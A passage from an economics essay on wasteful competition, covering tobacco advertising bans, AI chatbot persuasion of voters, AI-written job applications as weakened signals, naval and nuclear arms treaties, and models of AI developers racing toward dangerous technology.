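Steady sales after the ban are also only weak evidence that cigarette commercials drew nobody into smoking, because most anti-smoking messages disappeared from television along with the commercials. Before 1971, a rule that broadcasters had to air both sides of controversial questions had put those messages on the air. In 1970 the three big networks carried 1,560 of them, worth about a third as much as the cigarette commercials. If the commercials had drawn people into smoking while the messages had put people off, removing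 both could leave sales unchanged. Such messages do seem to have some effect, since Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated that $1.5 billion of anti-smoking publicity over five years could cut tobacco use by about 2 percent.

The industry's advertising budget fell sharply straight after the ban, then passed its earlier level within five years. Companies moved their money into print. In *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, Qi shows that simple models of a single round of competition cannot explain this recovery, and builds one in which companies respond to each other over time. The published version attributes 74 percent of the rise to these industry dynamics and 26 percent to learning, presumably about how to advertise well without television.

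Some economists found that the ban raised the industry's profits, as expected if the companies' commercials had been cancelling each other out, but the evidence is mixed. A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, went further and called the ban a case of an industry using regulation for its own ends. If so, the ban gave the companies a limit on television advertising that they could not have sustained by themselves, and they then spent the savings on competing elsewhere. Saffer and Chaloupka expected a similar result from a later ban on outdoor tobacco advertising, which they thought would change neither spending nor smoking by much.

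### Campaigns and chatbots

Elections are closer to a pure contest than cigarette sales are, because the number of seats is fixed. Campaign advertisements have small effects. In a 2024 experiment, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI chatbot moved some voters 3.9 points towards the opposing presidential candidate on a 100-point scale. AEI, an American think tank, notes that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which was therefore about one point.

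The same experiment gives some idea of how opposing messages add up. More than 2,300 participants talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the same candidate, but moved the other side's voters by about two to four points. If both chatbots spoke to every voter on the opposing side, half of the electorate would move about four points one way and the other half about two points the other way, so the average would shift by only about one point.

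The messages would still have moved the two camps slightly closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found in two experiments with American participants that AI reduced polarization on the war in Ukraine and on immigration. In the first experiment, polarization fell by 20 percentage points and the effect lasted a month. If better understanding between voters counts as a benefit, two campaigns could cancel each other's gains and still do some good.

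The strongest evidence on how AI compares with skilled people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people who chatted by text with a persuader and did not know whether it was a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI moved participants about 13 points on a 100-point scale, randomly chosen members of the public 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3.

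In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so roughly tripling the number of claims added about four points. If that relationship continued, another four points would require more than 100 claims in a 14-minute chat, more than most people could absorb.

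Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied to them had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Whether a contest between AI persuaders leaves voters better informed therefore depends mostly on the companies that build the systems and the campaigns that instruct them.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after one month. To hold voters' support, a campaign would have to keep talking to them,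 which would force its rival to keep responding.

Changing people's opinions may not win the contest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

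Hackenburg and colleagues discuss contests in which both sides have the best AI systems, though they did not test two AI persuaders arguing with the same person. They suggest that power in such contests could shift to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. If both campaigns pay the same supplier, part of their spending is a transfer to that supplier, but the supplier can then also tilt the result.

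Research on debate gives some evidence about what audiences learn from opposing advocates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answering questions about a story were right 84 percent of the time after hearing two people argue for opposite answers, and 74 percent after hearing only one advocate. With AI advocates the difference was not significant (78 percent with two and 80 percent with one), partly because the AI debaters were worse at presenting useful evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports debate, using two more recent AI advocates who argued over true and false claims. In these debates, each judge heard both sides in turn and could ask questions. Campaign messages rarely reach people that way, so the benefit may be much smaller outside the laboratory.

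### When a signal becomes cheap

People also spend time and money to persuade others about themselves. In economics, a *signal* is an action that takes time, money or effort, and that reveals something about a person because it would take more from other kinds of people. The economist Michael Spence applied the idea to job markets in 1973.

Suppose passing for strong rather than weak is worth $100 to an applicant. Each carefully tailored page of an application costs a strong applicant $10 of effort and a weak one $20. Once an employer expects five pages, a weak applicant would have to spend the whole $100 to copy a strong one, and so gains nothing by trying. The strong applicant writes five pages for $50, and the employer can tell the two apart. This spending changes who gets the job, and it isn't pure waste because the employer makes a better match.

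AI can make a signal uninformative by making it equally cheap for everyone to produce. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that a cover letter used to show real interest because a good one was hard to write and an applicant could not write one for every firm. A good letter no longer shows that interest if anyone can produce one for a few cents.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before such models were widespread, scoring one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once the models were widespread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would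 finish the job successfully.

Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to model the market without written applications. In the model, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Workers no longer spent any effort on writing, but the total benefit to workers and employers still fell by 1 percent, so the applications had been worth slightly more than the effort they took. Workers as a group would not have gained from agreeing to stop writing tailored applications, since their own benefit fell by 4 percent, mostly because wages fell.

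Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on more than 5 million applications to study what happened when the same website introduced a tool that writes applications with one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with hearing back rose by 22 percent. That favours established workers over newcomers. But the researchers found no change in total hiring or wages, a result they call preliminary. The simulated losses may be too high for this market, because employers could still use reputations, or they may take longer to appear, because the data end five months after the tool was introduced.

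*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

A signal can also become more wasteful while still distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones. In the example above, suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to $4 for the strong applicant and $5 for the weak one, including the time they spend checking it. The strong applicant must now write 20 pages to make copying cost the weak applicant $100. Those pages cost the strong applicant $80, which is $30 more than before, and the employer learns nothing new. The strong applicant spends more because the required spending depends on the ratio of the strong applicant's cost per page to the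 weak applicant's, which AI has raised from one half to four fifths.

The example is a simple case of the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), which shows that the extra signalling can outweigh the savings from AI. The paper also shows how a company that sells AI writing tools can profit from making them better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to buy more. If the extra cost gets too high, strong applicants stop trying to stand out. Employers can still separate the two groups with a test that AI helps with less, such as a supervised work trial, but only if they can run enough of them.

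Employers may keep asking for written applications that no longer help them. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study an employer who sees each applicant's work history and can also ask for written material, which some applicants can polish with less effort than others. They assume that skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. As differences in polishing skill grow, the written material adds less and less, until the best policy is to hire on work history alone. But an employer who cares only about getting good workers has no reason to stop asking, because the applicants do the writing. Their effort can use up nearly the whole value of getting the job. Qian and Yu suggest hiring the applicants with the strongest histories directly and giving some of the others the option to submit written material.

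### Whether cheap messages cut the waste

One prediction is that AI will reduce the cost of these contests. A campaign that spends a few dollars on AI to do the work of a hundred canvassers frees them for other jobs, and applicants no longer have to spend evenings writing letters that readers don't trust. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

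The contest model gives a reason to doubt that cheaper messages save rivals money, because a lower price for both sides leaves their spending unchanged, as it does with security tools. If two rivals each spend $25 and the price of a message falls from a dollar to a cent, each sends 2,500 messages instead of 25. The senders lose as much as before, and the audience has to deal with a hundred times as many messages. Cheaper messages reduce the senders' spending only if the audience stops responding to extra ones.

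Cui and colleagues cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45 percent in a year, and that many people consider AI a key cause. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers on Freelancer.com were receiving about 60 applications within a few minutes. An employer who spends two minutes on each application needs two hours to read 60 and nearly three hours to read 45 percent more. Employers can use AI to read the applications, but they still have to judge which applicants are good from text that AI wrote.

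Applicants are also turning to signals that AI cannot produce. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, recommends meeting current employees for coffee, because the applicant cannot use that time for anything else. An hour-long meeting also takes an hour of the employee's time. Writing a cover letter took only the applicant's time, so a shift from letters to coffee could increase the waste.

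In politics, most of the burden of AI persuasion would fall on the audience. If one campaign's AI talked to each of a million voters for 14 minutes, the voters would spend more than 230,000 hours, while the campaign might pay very little. However, voters can decline to talk. David Rand, who worked on the 2024 chatbot experiment, says in a Cornell University article on AIhub (2026) that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard. Limited attention could therefore cap the number of conversations, but campaigns would then compete for that attention.

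So far the evidence supports the hopeful prediction more strongly for senders of messages than for recipients. Workers on Freelancer.com spent less time writing and the market kept functioning, but nobody has measured the hours that employers and voters spend sorting through the extra messages.

### Cutting off contact

Sorting is a mild form of defence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a stricter one, tightly controlled contact with others, which would destroy far more value, though the loss would not appear in any budget.

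The cost of isolation can be roughly estimated. Suppose an adult spends three hours a day talking with friends and strangers, reading what other people write and following public debate, and values that time at $15 an hour, or about $16,400 a year. If isolation replaces this with supervised contact with a few trusted people, and that is worth half as much, it costs each person about $8,200 a year. For 100 million people that is $820 billion a year, not far below the $954 billion that the United States spent on its military in 2025. The real figure could be much higher, since many people would not give up half of their social life for $8,200 a year.

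Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on the danger and the alternatives. Suppose a normal life is worth 100 to someone, isolation lowers that value by 20, and successful manipulation reduces it to zero because the person then works for a rival's goals. Without other protection, isolation is better than doing nothing once the chance of manipulation is above 20 percent. Now add an AI filter that screens incoming messages and lowers the value by 2. If it stops nine in ten manipulation attempts, the expected loss is at most 12, so isolation is never worthwhile. If it stops only one in ten, either isolation or doing nothing is always at least as good as using the filter.

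Current evidence suggests that simple protections work reasonably well. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling participants a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that people can instruct the models to manipulate.

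Even these defences reduce trust somewhat. People who knew of the chatbot's intent found it less warm and more manipulative, and a warning about all language models also makes people warier of honest ones. Disclosure requires the sender to cooperate or someone else to detect the intent, and a hostile rival will not volunteer it. Today's systems, whose effect mostly fades within months, are far from justifying isolation. The danger is much stronger persuasion that filters cannot recognise.

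If people did start to isolate themselves, they would also harm others, who would lose friends and colleagues. Someone who honestly changed their mind might appear to have been manipulated, and their friends' filters might block them. A rival could cause all of this without persuading anyone, as long as enough people feared that it could persuade them.

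## When rivals can agree to stop

Burning leaves every rival worse off than a truce would, so they all have a reason to agree to one. This is the main reply to the worry about burning, and Christiano and Greenblatt both rely on it when they expect the long-run loss to be small. The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard version of this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

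Two countries bargain over $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose the first country would win with probability p, and war would cost it a fraction a of the stake and the second country a fraction b. Both then prefer peace if the first country gets a share between p − a and p + b. Such shares always exist when fighting costs something, both sides know the true odds, and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

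Avoiding war does not end the waste. Each country can raise p, its chance of winning, by arming, and a higher p earns it a better deal. Suppose the two countries always settle peacefully and split the $100 according to their chances of winning, which are proportional to their arms spending. This is Tullock's contest at r = 1, so each spends $25 on arms, and together they spend half of the stake without fighting. To save that money, they need a separate agreement on arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider arming more puzzling than war because both waste resources, but wars are rare and arming is almost universal.

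### Why bargains fail

Fearon gives three reasons why rational leaders may miss a deal that both sides would prefer.

One is *private information*. Each country knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that others don't, and it can get better terms by misleading them. If both countries in the example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know doesn't solve this, because a country that admits weakness gets a worse deal. In an arms race, bluffing also causes waste, because a country that exaggerates its strength leads its neighbour to arm against forces that don't exist.

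Another is the *commitment problem*. No higher authority can punish a country that breaks a promise. Suppose the two countries from the security dilemma agree to spend 5 units each on arms, which leaves each with 45. A country that secretly spends 20 gets 50 until its neighbour finds out, and after that both spend 20 and keep only 30. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating gains 5 units a year while hidden and loses 15 a year afterwards. If the countries value each year at 90 percent of the year before, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least 14 years.

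That is encouraging only if the cheater's advantage ends when its neighbour finds out. A secret programme might produce a decisive weapon before anyone discovers it. So an agreement depends on how quickly a country can arm compared with how quickly others notice and respond.

The last reason is that some stakes may be *indivisible*, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, because countries can add money to a deal, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided destructive wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two rivals could toss a coin for a throne, but the loser might fight anyway. A race for a technology that gives its first owner everything raises the same problem. The rivals could agree to develop it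 together or share it, but each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement.

### Battleships

In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Its preamble, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names the aim "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty set these limits on total tonnage:

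| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

The five powers also abandoned their existing battleship programmes. They had six months to make the surplus ships unfit for war, and another twelve to finish scrapping them. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so a navy could not make up for fewer ships by building much bigger ones.

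Japan gained from the naval treaty even though its limits were three fifths of the American and British ones. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared what a race would cost their economy. The head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific.

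The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that it didn't need them because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. A government that cheated would have had to hide a huge hull for several years, or its rivals would have found out in time to respond before the ship was finished.

Coe and Vaynman report that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued. The overall saving depends partly on what the navies bought instead. The treaty capped cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, lists 10 cruisers, 14 destroyers and 15 submarines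 in Japan's building programme for 1923–24, and 6 cruisers and 21 submarines in the American one.

Those lists don't prove that the treaty shifted spending, since both navies would have wanted some of these ships anyway. But a shift is plausible, and the cigarette companies made a similar one when they moved their advertising from television to print. Suppose each navy spends 30 on battleships and 10 on smaller ships. If a treaty cuts battleship spending to 10 but spending on smaller ships rises to 22, each navy saves only 8, not the 20 cut from battleships.

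The powers tried to extend the limits at a conference in Geneva in 1927 but failed (Hall 1982). They did limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, but naval limitation ended in 1936. Coe and Vaynman blame political changes in Germany and Japan, whose new leaders wanted a different division of power. A treaty that preserves the existing division is worth much less to a government that thinks it can win a better one.

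### What inspectors see

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice. Nobody could check such limits from outside the country, so France insisted on inspectors.

Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how few weapons it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France, and if the French had learned of the shortage, they would have had reason to doubt that promise.

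Coe and Vaynman use cases like this to explain why arms control is rare. Under an agreement, inspection must reveal enough that cheating would probably be caught, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to attack or to win the arms race. When the only inspections that can expose cheating also expose weaknesses, no level of inspection meets both conditions. This problem combines two of Fearon's obstacles. Britain's secret helped it only while it stayed secret, and while keeping it, Britain could not prove that it was honoring its word.

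In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect inspection, a country that cheated would be seen arming, just as it would be without an agreement. Signing would therefore leave neither side militarily worse off, and both would save the cost of arming as long as they complied.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since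 it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held American military secrets.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Both sides understood that some cheating might go unseen, but they judged the risk of detection high enough and the risk to their secrets low enough. The earlier Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) had avoided this tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Similar talks had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had by then become good enough to count missiles in fixed silos without inspectors.

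It is harder to establish whether such treaties reduced total spending. The INF Treaty abolished one kind of missile but left both countries free to spend on others. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says American agreements with the Soviet Union arguably stopped the nuclear race from getting worse. That is plausible but hard to verify, because we can't observe how the race would have gone without them.

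Inspection also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to confront cheating and, to protect negotiations, keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, a country that complies can lose share under a treaty meant to freeze shares.

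Coe and Vaynman find the conflict between transparency and security in three settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Negotiators clearly worried about the conflict, but some of the talks might have failed for other reasons too, so it did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

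### Developers in the shadow of disaster

Rival AI developers may face a loss that battleship builders did not, because their race could end in disaster for all of them. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why firms that would prefer a joint pause might race anyway.

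Two identical firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Until both firms stop, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and this risk depends only on the more advanced technology. Two firms that race side by side still end up with equal shares, though the loss here is a shared danger rather than wasted money.

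Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. At some point, the risk becomes so large that a firm would not want to continue even if its rival's technology stopped improving. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops as well. Because both can foresee this, neither continues, and the race ends without a treaty.

But perfect information can end a race without making it safe, because the firms may stop late. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, firms split a growing prize according to the difference between their technologies, as in Hirshleifer's version of the contest formula. With settings that appear in the paper, firms whose shares don't depend on technology stop at level 1.0, after running a 22 percent risk of disaster. If a lead brings a larger share, with a sensitivity of 1, the firms stop somewhere between levels 1.9 and 3.5, and the risk is between 44 and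 78 percent. These percentages follow from arbitrary settings, so they are not forecasts.

Next, suppose that news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. In the paper's main example, where a race would end in disaster after one period on average, this equilibrium exists when the average delay is more than 15 periods. With shorter delays, the firms in that example eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes first. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they race for too long, but by less as news gets faster.

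In this model, restraint is easier when the technology is more dangerous. If the risk per period falls from 1 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the longest delay that rules out endless racing drops from 15 periods to 7.

Finally, a firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Even this small chance matters, because continuing to race is nearly fatal. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can stop together at the start, though racing forever is also an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, a firm gains by stopping first and letting its rival follow, so racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium.

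Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm because a firm loses less by waiting for it. A firm that would have stopped on an agreed date can instead keep racing a little longer to see whether its rival stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is very fast. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore backfire between firms that deeply distrust each other. More trust, by contrast, never makes the outcome worse in this example.

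The model relies heavily on the rule that a stopped firm can never restart, which makes every stop binding. A real developer can pause a training run and resume it a month later, a problem Fudenberg and Koh leave to future work. The firms in their model also agree on how dangerous the technology is, but a real developer that thinks the danger is small would want to continue after its rival had stopped.

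### AI as inspector and as hiding place

Carlsmith describes a common hope that better technology will make it much easier for rivals to coordinate. AI could help most directly with inspection. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could examine everything and report only whether a country was complying, which would protect its other secrets. A human inspector remembers what he saw, and his government may ask him about it, but an AI system could in principle go through a rival's records, report "within the limit" or "over the limit", and then have its memory erased. The sensor from the INF talks did something similar for missiles. AI that reads satellite images could also make some inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for SALT I.

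Both sides would have to trust the system, and neutral inspectors have failed to secure that trust before. The CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections of his palaces, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding something. Software has the advantage that both sides can study the same code before they use it. But flaws can be hard to find, and the side with better AI would be better at planting them.

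AI development is also difficult to inspect. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection has to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, possible to make at many sites, or similar to civilian products. Software has all four traits. They similarly write that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact.

Their condition for a stable agreement shows how much speed matters. Suppose a successful secret programme is worth 100 to the cheater and costs 2 a year, while losing the agreement would cost it 30. If the programme has a 10 percent yearly chance of success, a 19 percent yearly chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, the chance of detection has to be about 90 percent.

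Large data centres are more like battleships in being big and slow to build, and they use a great deal of electricity. A limit on them would therefore be easier to check than a limit on software, but it would also restrict medicine, business and everything else that runs on the same computers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Coe and Vaynman give the extreme example of the interwar great powers, which could have made limits on mechanized armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but only by doing far too much harm to their civilian economies.

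Developers under a limit on data centres would also have reason to spend more on software that gets better results from the same machines, just as navies that could not build battleships could build cruisers. So even if an agreement on hardware were the easiest to enforce, it might save much less than it seemed to.

### Agreements under threat

An agreement can prevent any value from being destroyed and still go badly for the side that would lose more by fighting. In Fearon's example, each country loses $20 by fighting, and they get $50 each if they settle halfway between the splits that each would just accept. Suppose instead that war would cost the first country $35 and the second only $5. The first would now accept any amount above $15 rather than fight, and the second would fight rather than let the first have more than $55. Halfway between these is $35. The countries still avoid war,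 but the first gets $15 less than it did when the costs were equal.

Wei Dai's button game illustrates the same point. A side may even waste resources to look reckless or well prepared before the talks begin. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), which criticizes the treaties, contains a milder complaint of this kind, that because the United States had called the conference, Japan could expect it to make large concessions to ensure the talks succeeded.

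Fearon's argument also excludes states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Agents with locust-like values are an extreme case. Suppose the first side expects to win $50 on average by fighting, but the fight would cost it $20 and give the second side $10 worth of enjoyment. The first side would accept anything above $30, and the second would let it have up to $40, so a deal is still possible, though the first side would get less than $50. If the second side's enjoyment is worth more than $20, no split suits both, and better inspection cannot create one.

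## How large the loss could be under advanced AI

If rivals cannot agree to stop, the size of the loss depends on how much they can take from one another (the contestable fraction c), how decisive a lead in spending is (r) and how many rivals there are (n). In the production model, equal rivals burn this fraction of everything they have:

k·r / (1 − k + k·r), where k = c(n − 1)/n

With two rivals, r = 1 and c = 0.1, the rivals waste 5 percent. That is twice what the world spends on its armed forces, leaving some room for guards, cyber defence and rival advertising, so 5 percent is a reasonable rough figure for today. Advanced AI could raise or lower each of these numbers.

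### Whether property stays secure

Governments have practical reasons to protect the people they rule. They depend on taxes from people's work, and they need soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove these reasons by doing the work instead. They compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by income from oil or another resource and so depend little on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on data centres would be in much the same position.

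Two online essays disagree about what advanced AI would mean for people who own capital. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can do nearly all human work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), money will buy more than it does now, because it will buy labour in the form of machines, while states and companies will lose their incentive to care about people. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* points out that saving for the future only makes sense if the law steps in when someone steals your shares. Both could be right, in which case capital would become much more valuable but also harder to keep, and rivals would have more to fight over.

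The kind of wealth also matters, because a factory is easier to seize than a skill. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at about 60 percent. Suppose rivals could take 5 percent of income from labour and 20 percent of income from capital. The contestable fraction, c, would then be 0.11. If AI cut labour's share to 5 percent, c would rise to 0.19, even though no asset had become easier to take. For c to reach 0.8 this way, rivals would have to be able to take about 84 percent of income from capital, which would mean the legal order had more or less collapsed.

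*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt such a collapse. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Rich citizens pay for a legal system that would punish any of them who cheated on their taxes, and nothing obvious would stop this arrangement from continuing when nobody works. Trammell and Ho accept that some people will want a stronger guarantee. In the most extreme option they describe, each citizen owns machines fitted with a *kill switch*, which lets the owner shut them down or destroy them.

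Kill switches would lower c, the contestable fraction, because a machine that its owner can disable is worth little to a thief. If they defeated three in four seizures, a c of 0.8 would fall to 0.2, and two rivals would waste 10 percent instead of 40. But a hostile hacker who gained control of the switches could destroy the machines, and Trammell and Ho themselves warn of immense risks if governments implemented the switches badly.

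Dube and Vargas (2013) found some evidence from Colombia's civil war on what happens when wages fall and seizable wealth rises. Coffee growing uses a lot of labour, while oil production uses little. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose most in the coffee districts, because lower wages made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil region, because there was more to steal. Dube and Vargas trace part of this increase to the larger budgets of local governments. AI could cut wages, as the coffee slump did, and at the same time raise income from capital, as the oil boom did.

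This comparison has limits. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, find the same pattern in a model of a whole economy, but only if fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. If machines do the fighting, low wages no longer make it easier to recruit fighters. Valuable capital that can be seized would still be a danger. Generous payments to people without work would not necessarily help, because they do not increase what people give up by fighting unless fighters lose the payments.

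In computer security, c depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares what one more unit of AI spending does for each side. In its model, an attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also weakens the defender's AI. The second effect is zero until the defender has bought some AI, so a comparison made before the race begins omits it and may make AI look better for defenders than it is.

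### Decisiveness and the number of rivals

AI could make contests more decisive by reducing the role of luck. Tired officers misread radar screens and overworked lawyers miss documents, and such mistakes sometimes save the weaker side. Contests may also become more decisive if a developer with a small lead in AI can use it to improve its systems faster than anyone else.

Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future* gives the example of North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but much more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. Extra military spending buys the South very little against that threat. If AI made it easy to block missiles, a lead in conventional weapons would matter again. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats it as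 an open question whether AGI will alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Altering the balance would tend to raise r, and spreading destructive power would raise n.

How much value a higher r destroys depends on how secure property is. With two rivals, raising r from 1 to 2 raises the fraction of value destroyed from 5 to just under 10 percent if property is fairly secure (c = 0.1), and from 40 to 57 percent if it is much less secure (c = 0.8). If r rises far enough, though, a lead becomes so decisive that one side wins. That would end the destruction, but the loser would have lost its share.

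For now there are few serious competitors. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. More rivals would destroy more value, but at r = 1 the increase has a limit. If c is 0.8, two rivals destroy 40 percent of the value at stake, five destroy 64 percent, ten destroy 72 percent, and no number of rivals can destroy more than 80 percent. Going from two rivals to a thousand therefore at most doubles the loss.

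Extra rivals may do more harm by leading companies to neglect safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. The formula for the burned fraction leaves out this kind of loss.

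### What limits spending now

In the contest models, rivals can use up almost everything by competing, but countries have to feed their workers. Household consumption takes about 70 percent of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues. War can reduce that share, and Ukraine's military spending has reached 40 percent of GDP, but a government that cuts consumption too far ends up with workers who are hungry or on strike.

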